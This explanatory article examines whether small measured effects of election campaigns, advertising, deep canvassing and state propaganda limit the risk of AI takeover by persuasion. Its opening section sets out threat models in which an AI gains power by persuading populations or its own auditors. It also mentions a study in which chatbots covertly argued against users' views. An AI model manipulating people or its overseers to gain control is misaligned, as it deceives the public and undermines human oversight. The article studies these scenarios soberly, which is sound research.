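# Small measured effects of mass persuasion as a limit on AI takeover by social skill

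## What is the argument about persuasion and AI takeover?

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change the beliefs, votes or actions of large numbers of people through communication. Political campaigns, advertisers, charities and propaganda ministries all do it. Researchers have tried to measure how well it works for about a century, and many of the effects they have found are small. In recent years, people have cited these findings in a dispute over AI takeover, meaning an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over decisions that humans can no longer reverse. In some accounts of how a takeover could happen, the AI gains power largely by convincing people of things. Critics answer that people are much harder to convince than these accounts assume, and that the record of campaigns and advertising proves it.

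### From talking to power

Many takeover stories begin with an AI that has no money or soldiers and runs on somebody else's computers, so it needs people to carry out any physical part of its plan. It might get around this by stealing funds or breaking into other machines, but persuasion looks easier because it takes only a conversation. In *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence, the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) count as persuasion any message from a sender who has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, and they exclude payment and coercion. The takeover argument needs the same boundary, because an AI that bribes its helpers gains power through money.

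An AI seeking control through persuasion could target whole populations or just the people who oversee it. Burtell and Woodside (2023) consider whole populations in *Artificial Influence*. Ideas now spread slowly because they pass from person to person. A system that talks to millions of people directly, and tailors its words to each of them, could change opinion faster than political institutions can cope with, and Burtell and Woodside warn that such AI could contribute to a loss of human control over the future. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) mention that an AI with goals its developers never intended might try to persuade a much smaller group, the people whose job is to audit it.

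Essays from 2020 and 2021 by people working on AI risk developed the worry further, with strikingly little reliance on superhuman skill. The 2020 version was about persuasion tools: programs that test messages on audiences, select what people read, chat with them, or coach a human speaker on what to say next. Such tools can learn from millions of conversations with similar people, which no human persuader has time to do. The tools were expected to improve gradually, as were defences against them. Even so, societies might become somewhat worse at noticing and solving problems, including those posed by AI, and the ideologies with the best tools would spread at the expense of the rest. On this view, people could lose control well before any AI openly takes it, because control is lost once they can no longer change the outcome.

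The 2021 version of the argument already allowed for much of what critics now say. The evidence for existing persuasion techniques was mixed, and people should have evolved to resist manipulation by an untrusted stranger in a short exchange. But friends and partners probably do shape one another's views, and a chatbot can be a close companion to a million people, which no person has time to do. One demanding benchmark from that year was whether about half of people would trust an AI above their other sources after being warned that it might lie and talking to it for as long as they liked. A milder one was whether a personal AI companion would, after some months, influence its user about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, a level of influence many people already have over a partner.

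Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a post of 25 October 2023 that AI would persuade better than any human long before its general intelligence passed ours, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). He did not say what the outcomes would be, as Lee (2023) pointed out in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. In a 2025 podcast interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler), Altman described a case in which AI models "accidentally take over the world". In his scenario, everyone talks to the same model, which keeps learning from those conversations and subtly convinces people of something that nobody intended. Cowen replied that, as a professor, "I find people pretty hard to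 persuade, actually", and Altman hoped he was right.

### The objection as an argument

Cowen's remark is the objection in brief. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When skilled and well-funded humans attempt mass persuasion, the effects are small.
2. Whatever keeps those effects small would also bind an AI that persuades only as well as the best humans.
3. Gaining power by social skill requires changing many minds.
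4. So an AI that persuades only as well as the best humans could not gain power by social skill.

Each premise is open to challenge. The first is a claim about the historical record, and the most favorable figure for critics of the takeover scenario comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017). Its best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Someone disputing the premise can ask whether general elections are a fair sample of persuasion, or look for cases where persuaders did better, such as broadcasting under one party's control.

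The second premise applies the record of human persuasion to AI, and whether it holds depends on why the measured effects are small. If they are small because people hold settled views and pay little attention to politics, an equally skilled AI would face the same limits. Hackenburg and colleagues, who are not trying to play down AI persuasion, grant that AI does not obviously remove either of these constraints. If instead human persuaders fail because there are too few of them and they run out of time, an AI could match the best human in each conversation and still achieve far more in total. Anyone who thinks that a few dozen officials or executives hold the power that matters will reject the third premise.

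The conclusion also applies only to human-level persuasion, meaning persuasion about as good as that of the best human persuaders under the same conditions. It doesn't cover superhuman persuasion, which would be clearly better than any human's under the same conditions. A critic who wants general reassurance must therefore also claim that AI will stay near the human level, and some do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that chance plays a large part in whether such persuasion works, and that humans are already close to the limit of what skill can add.

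The prediction is specifically about persuading people to act against their self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that subjects in tests of AI persuasion usually give up nothing, or at most a small sum such as a £20 bonus donated to charity, so the tests reveal little about whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI beats expert human persuaders in text conversations about policy. That is superhuman persuasion under one set of conditions, but it doesn't settle the prediction about acts against self-interest.

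### How researchers measure persuasion

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a "small" effect. The same campaign can look weak or powerful depending on the study's design and the unit used to report the result.

In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, assign them at random to see a message or have a conversation, and then question them. Hackenburg and colleagues had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rate it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. This design gives a clean comparison, but it guarantees that the conversation takes place, which a real persuader cannot count on. A field experiment also uses random assignment, but the message reaches people in their ordinary lives, where they may ignore it. A natural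 experiment relies on an accident of history or geography instead of random assignment. For example, Fox News spread across American cable systems between 1996 and 2000. Which towns received it was largely a matter of chance once researchers had allowed for other differences between them, so economists could compare the votes of towns with and without it.

Researchers then need an outcome to measure. A percentage-point effect is the treated group's average minus the control group's, but the points may be on a 0–100 attitude scale or a share of people, and the two are easy to confuse. A five-point effect on an attitude scale might mean that everyone became slightly warmer towards a policy and nobody changed sides, whereas five points of vote share means that the side gained five voters in every hundred. People may also change their answer without much change in their underlying attitude. Burtell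 and Woodside take from the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues a distinction between opinions, which are the answers people usually give to a question, and attitudes, which are their inclination to approach or avoid something. They expect the most dangerous effects to come from changing attitudes, because attitudes are closer to action.

Researchers compare studies that use different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports its results in several units, so readers can use it to convert between them. For eight weeks, one group used an everyday chatbot with covert instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Another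 group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation inside a survey.

| Unit of the effect | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point attitude scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points of people, if support for a monthly payment of $1,500 were a yes/no vote | 1 | 21 |

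The last row can't be applied to other studies, because the number of votes a given shift in attitude produces depends on how many people were close to the line between yes and no beforehand. The one-point figure in the covert column is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

The covert figures are intent-to-treat effects, which average over everyone assigned to receive the persuasion, including the 40% it never reached because their conversations gave the chatbot no opening to mention basic income. If those people did not change their views, the effect on the remaining 60% was 0.034 divided by 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. The 0.034 figure is more useful for predicting what a whole campaign will achieve, while 0.057 is closer to the strength of the message itself.

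Persuasive effects also decay over time, and most studies question people minutes after the message. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on the 0–100 scale to 1.9. A short-lived effect can still decide a vote held the next day, but it would do less for a plan that needs people to stay convinced.

### The persuasion rate

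Economists often use a measure that corrects for two reasons why an effective message can produce a small average effect: few people received it, or most of those who did already agreed. The persuasion rate estimates the share of people whom a message moved, among those who received it and were not already persuaded. DellaVigna and Gentzkow define it as

$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

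Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the message urges, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares who received it, and $y_0$ is the share who would have done it with no message. The formula assumes that the people who act in either group are those who would have acted anyway, plus a fixed fraction of the others who got the message. Subtracting $y_C$ from $y_T$ and solving for that fraction gives the formula. Researchers can rarely observe $y_0$, so they usually use $y_C$ instead.

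In an invented example, a campaign for a new tax runs radio spots in one town and none in a similar town nearby. The tax gets 43% of the vote in the first town and 40% in the second. Only a quarter of the first town's voters heard the spots, and nobody in the second did. The persuasion rate is 100 × (0.03 / 0.25) × (1 / 0.6), which is 20%. Counting voters gives the same answer. Of 1,000 voters in the first town, 250 heard the spots, and 100 of these already favoured the tax. The campaign won over 30 of the other 150, which is 3% of the 1,000.

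The 3 points and the 20% both describe the same campaign correctly, so a critic of takeover stories can quote the first and a worried reader the second. The campaign gained 3 points, and the 20% suggests what it might have gained with more reach. If all 1,000 voters had heard the spots and responded at the same rate, the gain would have been 12 points. The same response rate is a big assumption, since people who never tune in may be harder to persuade than people who do. The gap between the two measures can be wider in real data. Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2000 by about half a percentage point in the towns that carried it, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow convert into a persuasion rate of 11.6% of the audience that was not already Republican.

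Converting an average effect into a persuasion rate depends on assumptions. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) sorts the people who receive a message into those already persuaded, those who cannot be persuaded, and those the message persuades. The average effect is the third group's share of the whole audience, so it understates how persuasive a message is when most of the audience already agrees. The persuasion rate is that group's share of the people who were not already persuaded. But this sorting assumes that the message puts off nobody who would otherwise have agreed. If it does put some people off, they offset part of the gain, and the message has persuaded more people than the calculation suggests. However, Jun and Lee's earlier paper, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, finds that the commonly used formula often overstates the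 true rate.

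## How much do campaigns and advertising change minds?

Most of the evidence that skilled, well-funded persuaders achieve little comes from American elections. Campaigns there spend billions of dollars, and for about two decades some have let political scientists randomly choose which voters to contact.

The word "small" can refer to three findings in this research. Sometimes the average effect is zero, and the study has enough data to exclude anything much larger. Sometimes the effect is small but real, so the margin of error excludes zero. And sometimes the effect is too small for the study to detect, so the margin of error includes both zero and effects that a campaign would pay for. Researchers write "no significant effect" both for a well-measured zero and for a study that had too few people, so the margin of error matters as much as the estimate.

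### Contact and advertising before a general election

The figure of zero comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, in which the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments with nine studies of their own. They looked for every public study that credibly measured how mail, phone calls, doorstep visits, leaflets, television or online advertisements affected Americans' choice of candidate. Where possible they used the effect on people whom the campaign actually reached, so unanswered doors do not explain the low numbers. These are the averages for the existing studies:

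| Election and timing | Average effect, percentage points of vote share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

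In the last two months before a general election, campaigns gained about one vote for every 800 people they contacted. The upper end of the confidence interval is one in 175, or just over half a point, so the average effect is close to zero. Judging by the published margins of error, one large mail experiment supplies about 70% of the weight in that average. The evidence on phone calls and doorstep visits was much thinner. Eight studies averaged −2 points with a standard error of 1.7, so they were compatible with a gain of one point or a loss of five.

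To fill this gap, Kalla and Broockman ran randomized experiments in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO labour federation that canvasses door to door. The organization recruited voters by mail into an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects. Canvassers then visited these voters and gave some the campaign's pitch and others an unrelated message. Only people who came to the door received the follow-up surveys, so the researchers were comparing people who had all had a conversation. Within two months of the 2016 election, the pitch changed support for the candidate by −0.005 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.020. That is a loss of about a quarter of a point of vote share, with a margin of error of about two points.

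Bad canvassing doesn't explain the result, since the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. Opposing campaigns can't have cancelled each other out either, because the experiments assigned individual voters at random, and an opponent had no way to aim its reply only at those who received the messages. When old and new studies are pooled, personal contact close to a general election gains 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Doorstep persuasion may be worth a point or so, but the data exclude a much larger effect.

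### Where campaigns did move votes

Kalla and Broockman found effects in general elections under two rare conditions. One was timing. Several campaigns gained votes when they contacted people months ahead and researchers questioned those people straight away. For three of these campaigns, researchers also questioned voters again nearer the election and measured what the same method achieved late in the race. The effects, in percentage points of vote share, were:

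| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail in state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television for Governor Rick Perry | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Doorstep visits in the 2016 Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Only the effects of early contact measured immediately afterward differ reliably from zero. The effect of the Perry advertisements disappeared within a week. So a campaign that tests its message in June may conclude that the message is powerful, even if the message has gained it nothing by November.

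The other condition was an unusual opponent combined with extensive work to find voters who might switch. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a pro-choice group surveyed voters and wrote to those who called themselves pro-choice about the Republican incumbent's record on abortion, which many of them had misunderstood. The letters changed the vote by 3.9 points. The method is hard to copy because most voters never answer a survey, and a campaign can't know which of those voters to write to. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters appeared to move towards the Democrat and white voters away from him. The group had not foreseen this and then removed many white voters from its list.

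Early experiments may help campaigns choose which voters to canvass, but the evidence is uncertain. *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters About Candidates*, by Kalla and Broockman, reports that one state's canvassers gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race when such experiments guided their choice of voters than when polls, experience and intuition did. In another state, canvassers with the same guidance gained 9.3 votes per 100 conversations in a Senate race. These would be large gains compared with an average effect of zero. However, the full article pools four comparisons of targeted canvassing in Ohio and North Carolina, none of them randomized, and finds an effect of 0.018 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.021. Only the Ohio presidential comparison was statistically significant, and Kalla and Broockman warn that it could be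 a fluke.

Campaigns also did better in ballot measures and primaries, where voters can't choose by party label. The effect on ballot measures was small but real, at 3.2 points. Kalla and Broockman call the evidence on primaries equally clear. That seems too strong, because the interval includes zero and the seven estimates behind it range from 0.4 to 42 points. The Philadelphia result adds some support for an effect in primaries. The well-known estimate of zero applies to the choice between a Republican and a Democrat shortly before election day, when American voters' minds are about as settled as they ever are.

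The experiments also cover only part of what campaigns do. They cannot measure the effect of a candidate changing position or attracting different news coverage, and most of them measured the effect of one additional contact rather than a whole campaign. Many gains that are each too small to detect could add up. Campaigns can also get their existing supporters to vote. Working America's canvassers raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two percentage points in 2016, and Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that the canvassers would have gained fewer votes if they had spent the time on persuasion.

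### What one advertisement does

Television takes the largest share of campaign money, yet Kalla and Broockman found few field experiments on it. Survey experiments fill some of the gap. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they showed a representative sample either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked people to rate the candidates and say how they would vote. The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, a small but real effect. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size, so the study could not distinguish the effect on votes from zero.

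Coppock and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether small average effects conceal large effects on particular people. An advertisement that wins over independents but annoys partisans, for example, might look useless on average. They found little sign of this. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people inside and outside the battleground states, and attacks worked about as well as praise. Results for single weeks varied more because each sample had only 1,000 or 2,000 people. The largest gain in a candidate's rating was 0.43 points. The published article gave it as more than 0.5, one of eight errors that the *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects without changing any conclusion. If journals had printed only the statistically significant weeks, readers would have seen a few large effects, most of them in the wrong direction.

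*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 video advertisements that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people through a company called Swayable. The data included every such experiment the company ran in the 2018 and 2020 elections, so campaigns could not leave out unsuccessful tests. Viewers rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. The average advertisement added 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

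The presidential figure has a confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.0. The figure is almost the same as the 0.7 points that Coppock and colleagues could not distinguish from zero, and it stays similar when the researchers count people on each side instead of averaging the scale. The advertisements of 2016 and 2020 were probably about equally persuasive, and the later effect could be distinguished from zero because the data included nine times as many people.

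Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the advertisements' true effects had a standard deviation of about half the average effect, so an advertisement 50% stronger or weaker than average is not unusual. Predicting which ones would work best proved nearly impossible. Research assistants coded each video for tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and other features that scholars or consultants consider important, but features associated with stronger effects in 2018 typically were not in 2020. Campaigns can still test their advertisements. In the researchers' simulations, a Senate campaign with a media budget between $500,000 and $5 million did best when it spent 10% to 13% of the money on producing and testing alternatives.

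Campaign messages also seem to persuade voters more when voters know less about the candidate. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, ran four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential race, with 291 messages and 113,742 people. Messages about Joe Biden, whom voters knew less well, moved them more than messages about Donald Trump. Messages that contained more information also had larger effects. Some people moved away from their own party's candidate, which suggests that partisans don't simply ignore the other side.

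All these figures come from people who had just watched or read the message as part of a survey. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that studies probably overstate the effect of one campaign element when they isolate it from everything around it. Hewitt and colleagues also expect much smaller effects in ordinary life, and their simulations use an existing estimate that television advertising costs about $200 per vote. At that price, advertising does win votes, but a field experiment would need an enormous sample to detect the effect.

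### Whole advertising campaigns

One complaint about field experiments is that they add a single leaflet or advertisement to the many people already see. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, published in March 2026, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed advertisements instead. With the help of Meta, which owns both platforms, they replaced all political advertisements in some users' feeds with non-political ones for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. About 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users took part, including a comparison group who still saw political advertisements. The average Facebook user in that group saw 132 of them over the six weeks.

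Removing them had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, trust in the election, donations, turnout or Trump's favourability. For several of these outcomes, the true average effect is close to zero. For Trump's favourability, the data rule out effects above 0.024 standard deviations.

The result for votes is less conclusive. Democrats mostly saw advertisements for Biden and Republicans mostly saw advertisements for Trump, so opposite effects could cancel out in the average. Allcott and colleagues therefore also estimated how many votes each party gained among its own supporters, counting a switch from one candidate to the other as two. They found a gain of 2 net votes for every 100 people who saw the advertisements, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. They can rule out a return of more than 30 net votes per $1,000, but an earlier estimate for television is only about 6.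 Facebook advertising could therefore be several times as cost-effective as television and still have an effect too small to detect in an experiment with tens of thousands of people.

The experiment is also limited evidence about persuasion because it measured the advertising that campaigns chose to run on social media, most of which wasn't meant to change minds. Of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users in the comparison group saw, 46% asked for donations and only 26% were meant to persuade. Most of the advertisements went to people who already supported the party that paid for them.

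In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million advertising programme that urged voters with middling or low political knowledge to choose Biden over Trump. It ran for eight months in five battleground states in 2020. Turnout did not change on average. It rose by 0.4 percentage points among people likely to favour Biden and fell by 0.3 among those likely to favour Trump, and the difference between the two effects was just statistically significant. The experiment measured whether people voted but not whom they chose, so it doesn't show how many changed their minds. Still, eight months of advertising is far more than one leaflet, and its measured effect on turnout was under one percentage point in both groups.

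Smaller experiments on digital advertising measure effects on votes even less precisely. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned advertisements to voting precincts and found a small effect on the Democratic vote share, an estimate they consider fairly precise. But the advertisements had only about 1.1 million views. When Allcott and colleagues convert the result into votes per 1,000 views, the standard error is 8 votes. In their own experiment, it is between 0.2 and 0.5 votes, depending on which advertisements they count as presidential.

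### Advertising for products

*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), by the economists Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, estimated how television advertising affected sales for 288 consumer brands. Doubling its advertising would raise the median brand's sales by about 1%. The economists could not distinguish the effect from zero for two-thirds of the brands. More than 80% of the brands lost money on their last dollar of advertising, so they could have earned more by advertising less.

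Companies may keep buying ads that lose money partly because they can't measure the losses. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examines 25 large field experiments on digital advertising, most of which reached millions of customers. The typical confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a company often couldn't tell a campaign that wasted half its budget from one that made a healthy profit.

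An invented example shows why the returns on advertising are hard to measure. Suppose a shop spends 20 cents per person on an advertisement and keeps half of every sale as profit. To break even, the advertisement has to raise sales by 40 cents per person. If customers spend $10 on average, but most spend nothing and a few spend hundreds, the standard deviation might be $100. The break-even effect is then 0.004 standard deviations. Even with two million people who see the advertisement and two million who do not, the margin of error on sales is about 20 cents per person either way. That is 10 cents of profit, or 50 percentage points of return on the 20 cents spent. Because advertising costs so little per person, an effect this small can determine whether a company makes or loses a lot of money. But as a measure of how far words can move people, it is close to zero whether or not the advertisement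 is profitable.

### Deep canvassing

The best evidence of lasting change comes from deep canvassing, in which a canvasser has a long, non-judgmental conversation with a voter on the doorstep. Good Authority's *How can you change minds on hot-button political issues* describes a script for these conversations. The canvasser asks where the voter stands on a numerical scale, why that number feels right, and what they see on either side of the issue. The two then swap stories. If the subject is discrimination against transgender people, the canvasser might describe a time when they or a friend suffered it, then ask whether the voter has ever been treated differently for who they are. Many voters answer with something personal, and the canvasser asks them to think about how their experience might resemble a transgender person's.

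An early study of this method reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser changed attitudes for at least nine months, and it attracted funding and imitators. According to The Assembly, Broockman and Kalla, then graduate students, could not replicate the study and documented their concerns, and it turned out to be fraudulent. They then ran their own experiment in Miami, published in *Science* in 2016. According to the campaign agency Blue State, conversations of around ten minutes made people about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale, and the change was still there three months later. It was larger than the average rise in Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012.

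*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three further experiments on attitudes to transgender people and unauthorized immigrants. The effects were about 0.1 standard deviations, roughly half the size of the Miami result. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, that would be equivalent to five people in every hundred changing their answer. In one experiment, canvassers who used only arguments had no effect on attitudes to immigration, while those who also exchanged stories with voters changed attitudes for at least four months.

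The effects of deep canvassing don't always last. In *Can deep canvassing promote anti-carceral attitudes*, a field experiment on jail policy, support for putting fewer people in jail was higher a week after the conversations, but the gains held up poorly both after a counter-message and after six months. These studies don't contradict the zero effect found for general elections, because the canvassers talked about prejudice and policy and didn't ask anyone to abandon a party.

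The main cost of canvassing is labour. In Kalla and Broockman's three experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters, about 30 each. At that rate, talking to a million people would take more than 33,000 canvassers.

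## Did propaganda and partisan broadcasting move whole populations?

Campaign workers get a few minutes of a voter's attention, and their opponents usually get some too. Governments and broadcasters have sometimes held people's attention for years, and some dictatorships have silenced nearly all opposition. If campaigns have small effects mainly because contact is brief and messages compete, propaganda and partisan broadcasting should have much larger effects.

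Researchers can't randomly assign people to live under a dictatorship, so most of this evidence comes from natural experiments. Radio studies usually rely on chance differences in reception caused by the landscape. A hill can block the signal to one village but not the next, and it has no other obvious connection with local politics. But reception maps only show where people could listen, and researchers seldom know who did.

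### Radio and schools under the Nazis

In their 2015 paper *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, the economist Maja Adena and colleagues compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals. Before 1933, the Weimar government used radio news to promote itself, and Nazi support grew more slowly where people could hear it. The broadcasts turned pro-Nazi after Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and by the last competitive election, on 5 March, access to radio was helping the party. In the following years, radio also helped the Nazis recruit members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

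The effect of the antisemitic broadcasts depended on what listeners already believed. The broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and reduced support for the Nazi message where antisemitism had historically been weak.

The main doubt is that places with good reception may have differed from the rest in ways that Adena and colleagues could not measure. The reversal in 1933 weakens this doubt, because a lasting difference between places can't easily explain why radio first hurt the Nazis and then helped them a few weeks into Hitler's government. However, police and stormtroopers were attacking the party's opponents by then. If they did so more often where reception was good, violence caused part of the apparent persuasion. The Nazis gained control of the radio by getting into office, so their broadcasts can't explain how they got there.

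Nazi schools had a younger audience, and attendance was compulsory. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans seven questions about Jews. In place of random assignment, the paper compared people by year of birth, since only some generations grew up under the regime. About 10% of people born in the 1930s gave extreme answers to all three questions that concerned only Jews, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. That was more than double the share among people born in the decade before or the decade after. After adjustment for education and other characteristics, the share was 5.8 percentage points higher in the 1930s generation than among everyone else, on top of a base of 3.6%.

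The average shift was smaller. On a scale from 1 to 7, people born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher than everyone else, or 0.20 points higher than others born before 1950. Voigtländer and Voth's conversions imply a standard deviation of a little over one point, so the gaps are about 0.3 and just under 0.2 standard deviations. Deep canvassers achieved about 0.1 with a single conversation. But researchers followed the canvassers' effects for months, while the gap between German generations remained half a century after the regime fell. The moderate shift in the average also came with more than twice as many extremists, and for some purposes a committed minority matters more than the average.

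Indoctrination had its largest effect where prejudice was already common. Voigtländer and Voth compared areas by the vote share of openly antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Their estimates imply that where this vote share was ten percentage points higher, the share of extremists was about 4.4 points higher among people born in the 1930s, but only 0.4 points higher in other generations. Voth told the Associated Press that indoctrination "has to be compatible to something people already believe", as The Forward reported.

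Voigtländer and Voth also found that this generation became no more antisemitic in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members per head than in other towns. The estimates were close enough to zero to rule out more than a small effect. They conclude by elimination that schools and youth organizations were probably the main cause, since these institutions operated everywhere and no region without them was available for comparison. This finding doesn't contradict Adena and colleagues, who measured what people did at the time. Radio could have encouraged adults to denounce their neighbours without adding much to what children learned at school.

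Germans born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation as children, and any of these might have affected their later views. Studies that compare places with better and worse reception because of hills and transmitters avoid this problem. The regional pattern counts against this explanation, since it is hard to see why bombing would create antisemites mainly where antisemitic parties had once done well. Some of the ages also fit poorly with an effect of Nazi schooling. A child born in 1939 was six when the war ended and can't have had much of it, though Voigtländer and Voth point to evidence that preschool children already favour their own group. Men born in the 1920s had more Nazi schooling but include no unusual number of extremists. Voigtländer and Voth explain this by arguing that many young fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died, and the unusual number of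 extremists among women born in the same decade supports their argument.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed between half a million and a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Throughout the killings, the country's most popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called for the extermination of the Tutsi. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated in *Propaganda and Conflict* how many people took part because of its broadcasts.

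Rwanda is almost entirely hilly, and RTLM had only two transmitters. Yanagizawa-Drott used engineering software to predict which parts of 1,065 villages could receive the station. He compared villages within the same small district, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter, so the remaining differences in reception came mostly from the hills in between. He measured participation in the genocide by counting the people local courts later prosecuted. An increase of one standard deviation in a village's radio coverage was associated with 12–13% more participants. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect.

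Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants nationwide, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. Militia members are a disproportionate share of the 51,000. Reception added an estimated 6,000 of them in the villages that had it and 16,000 in villages nearby, which together is more than a quarter of the 77,000 people prosecuted for militia violence. The other 29,000 or so are about 7% of those prosecuted for acting outside organized groups, and among them he found no spread from village to village. This pattern fits accounts from perpetrators, in which the radio won over a few influential locals who then recruited others in person.

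Some of this effect came from coercion, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow's definition of persuasion excludes. RTLM had close ties to the government and began speaking for it in April 1994. Its broadcasts combined persuasion with coercion, telling listeners that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that those who refused to take part counted as accomplices of the enemy. The threat was real, because soldiers and militias killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the new policy.

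The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that the radio mattered as much as people commonly believe. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence* (2007), he examined who could hear RTLM, what it broadcast and when, and how perpetrators explained their actions. He rejected the view that the station was a primary cause of the genocide. According to The Atlantic's *Kenyan Trial Asks, Can Journalism Be a War Crime?*, he found that face-to-face recruitment by local leaders mattered more. In the 2019 version of his study, Straus does accept that RTLM set off some attacks, particularly in and around the capital.

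Gordon Danning objects to the method in an article that the free-speech organization FIRE has summarized. He argues that radio reception can be a poor measure of listening, and that researchers can't know whether it is without detailed knowledge of how people in a place use the radio. Yanagizawa-Drott had no listening figures, and only about a third of households in an average district owned a radio. If very few villagers heard the broadcasts, something else must explain why villages with reception had more killers. No other explanation is obvious, because reception was unrelated to the other village characteristics Yanagizawa-Drott could check, though he couldn't check them all.

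Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than they seem to. A 10% effect leaves 90% of participation to other causes, and both describe a radio station that worked largely through local organizers. Still, tens of thousands of additional killers is an enormous effect in moral terms. A message can do great harm by moving a small share of a population when those people are already close to violence and the state has removed the penalties.

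### Broadcasters outside government

Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest, broadcast without state backing. His American radio programme mixed populism with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism, and drew 30 million listeners a week in the 1930s. He had supported President Franklin Roosevelt before turning against him. In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, Wang (2021) used differences in signal strength caused by terrain to estimate the broadcasts' effect on Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered that share by about two percentage points, according to Sciencenews.dk's *Tianyi Wang*. The effect was larger among Catholics and persisted after Coughlin left the air.

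In an interview with the American Economic Association, Wang put Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%. This figure is less certain than the effect on votes because it also depends on an estimate of how many people listened.

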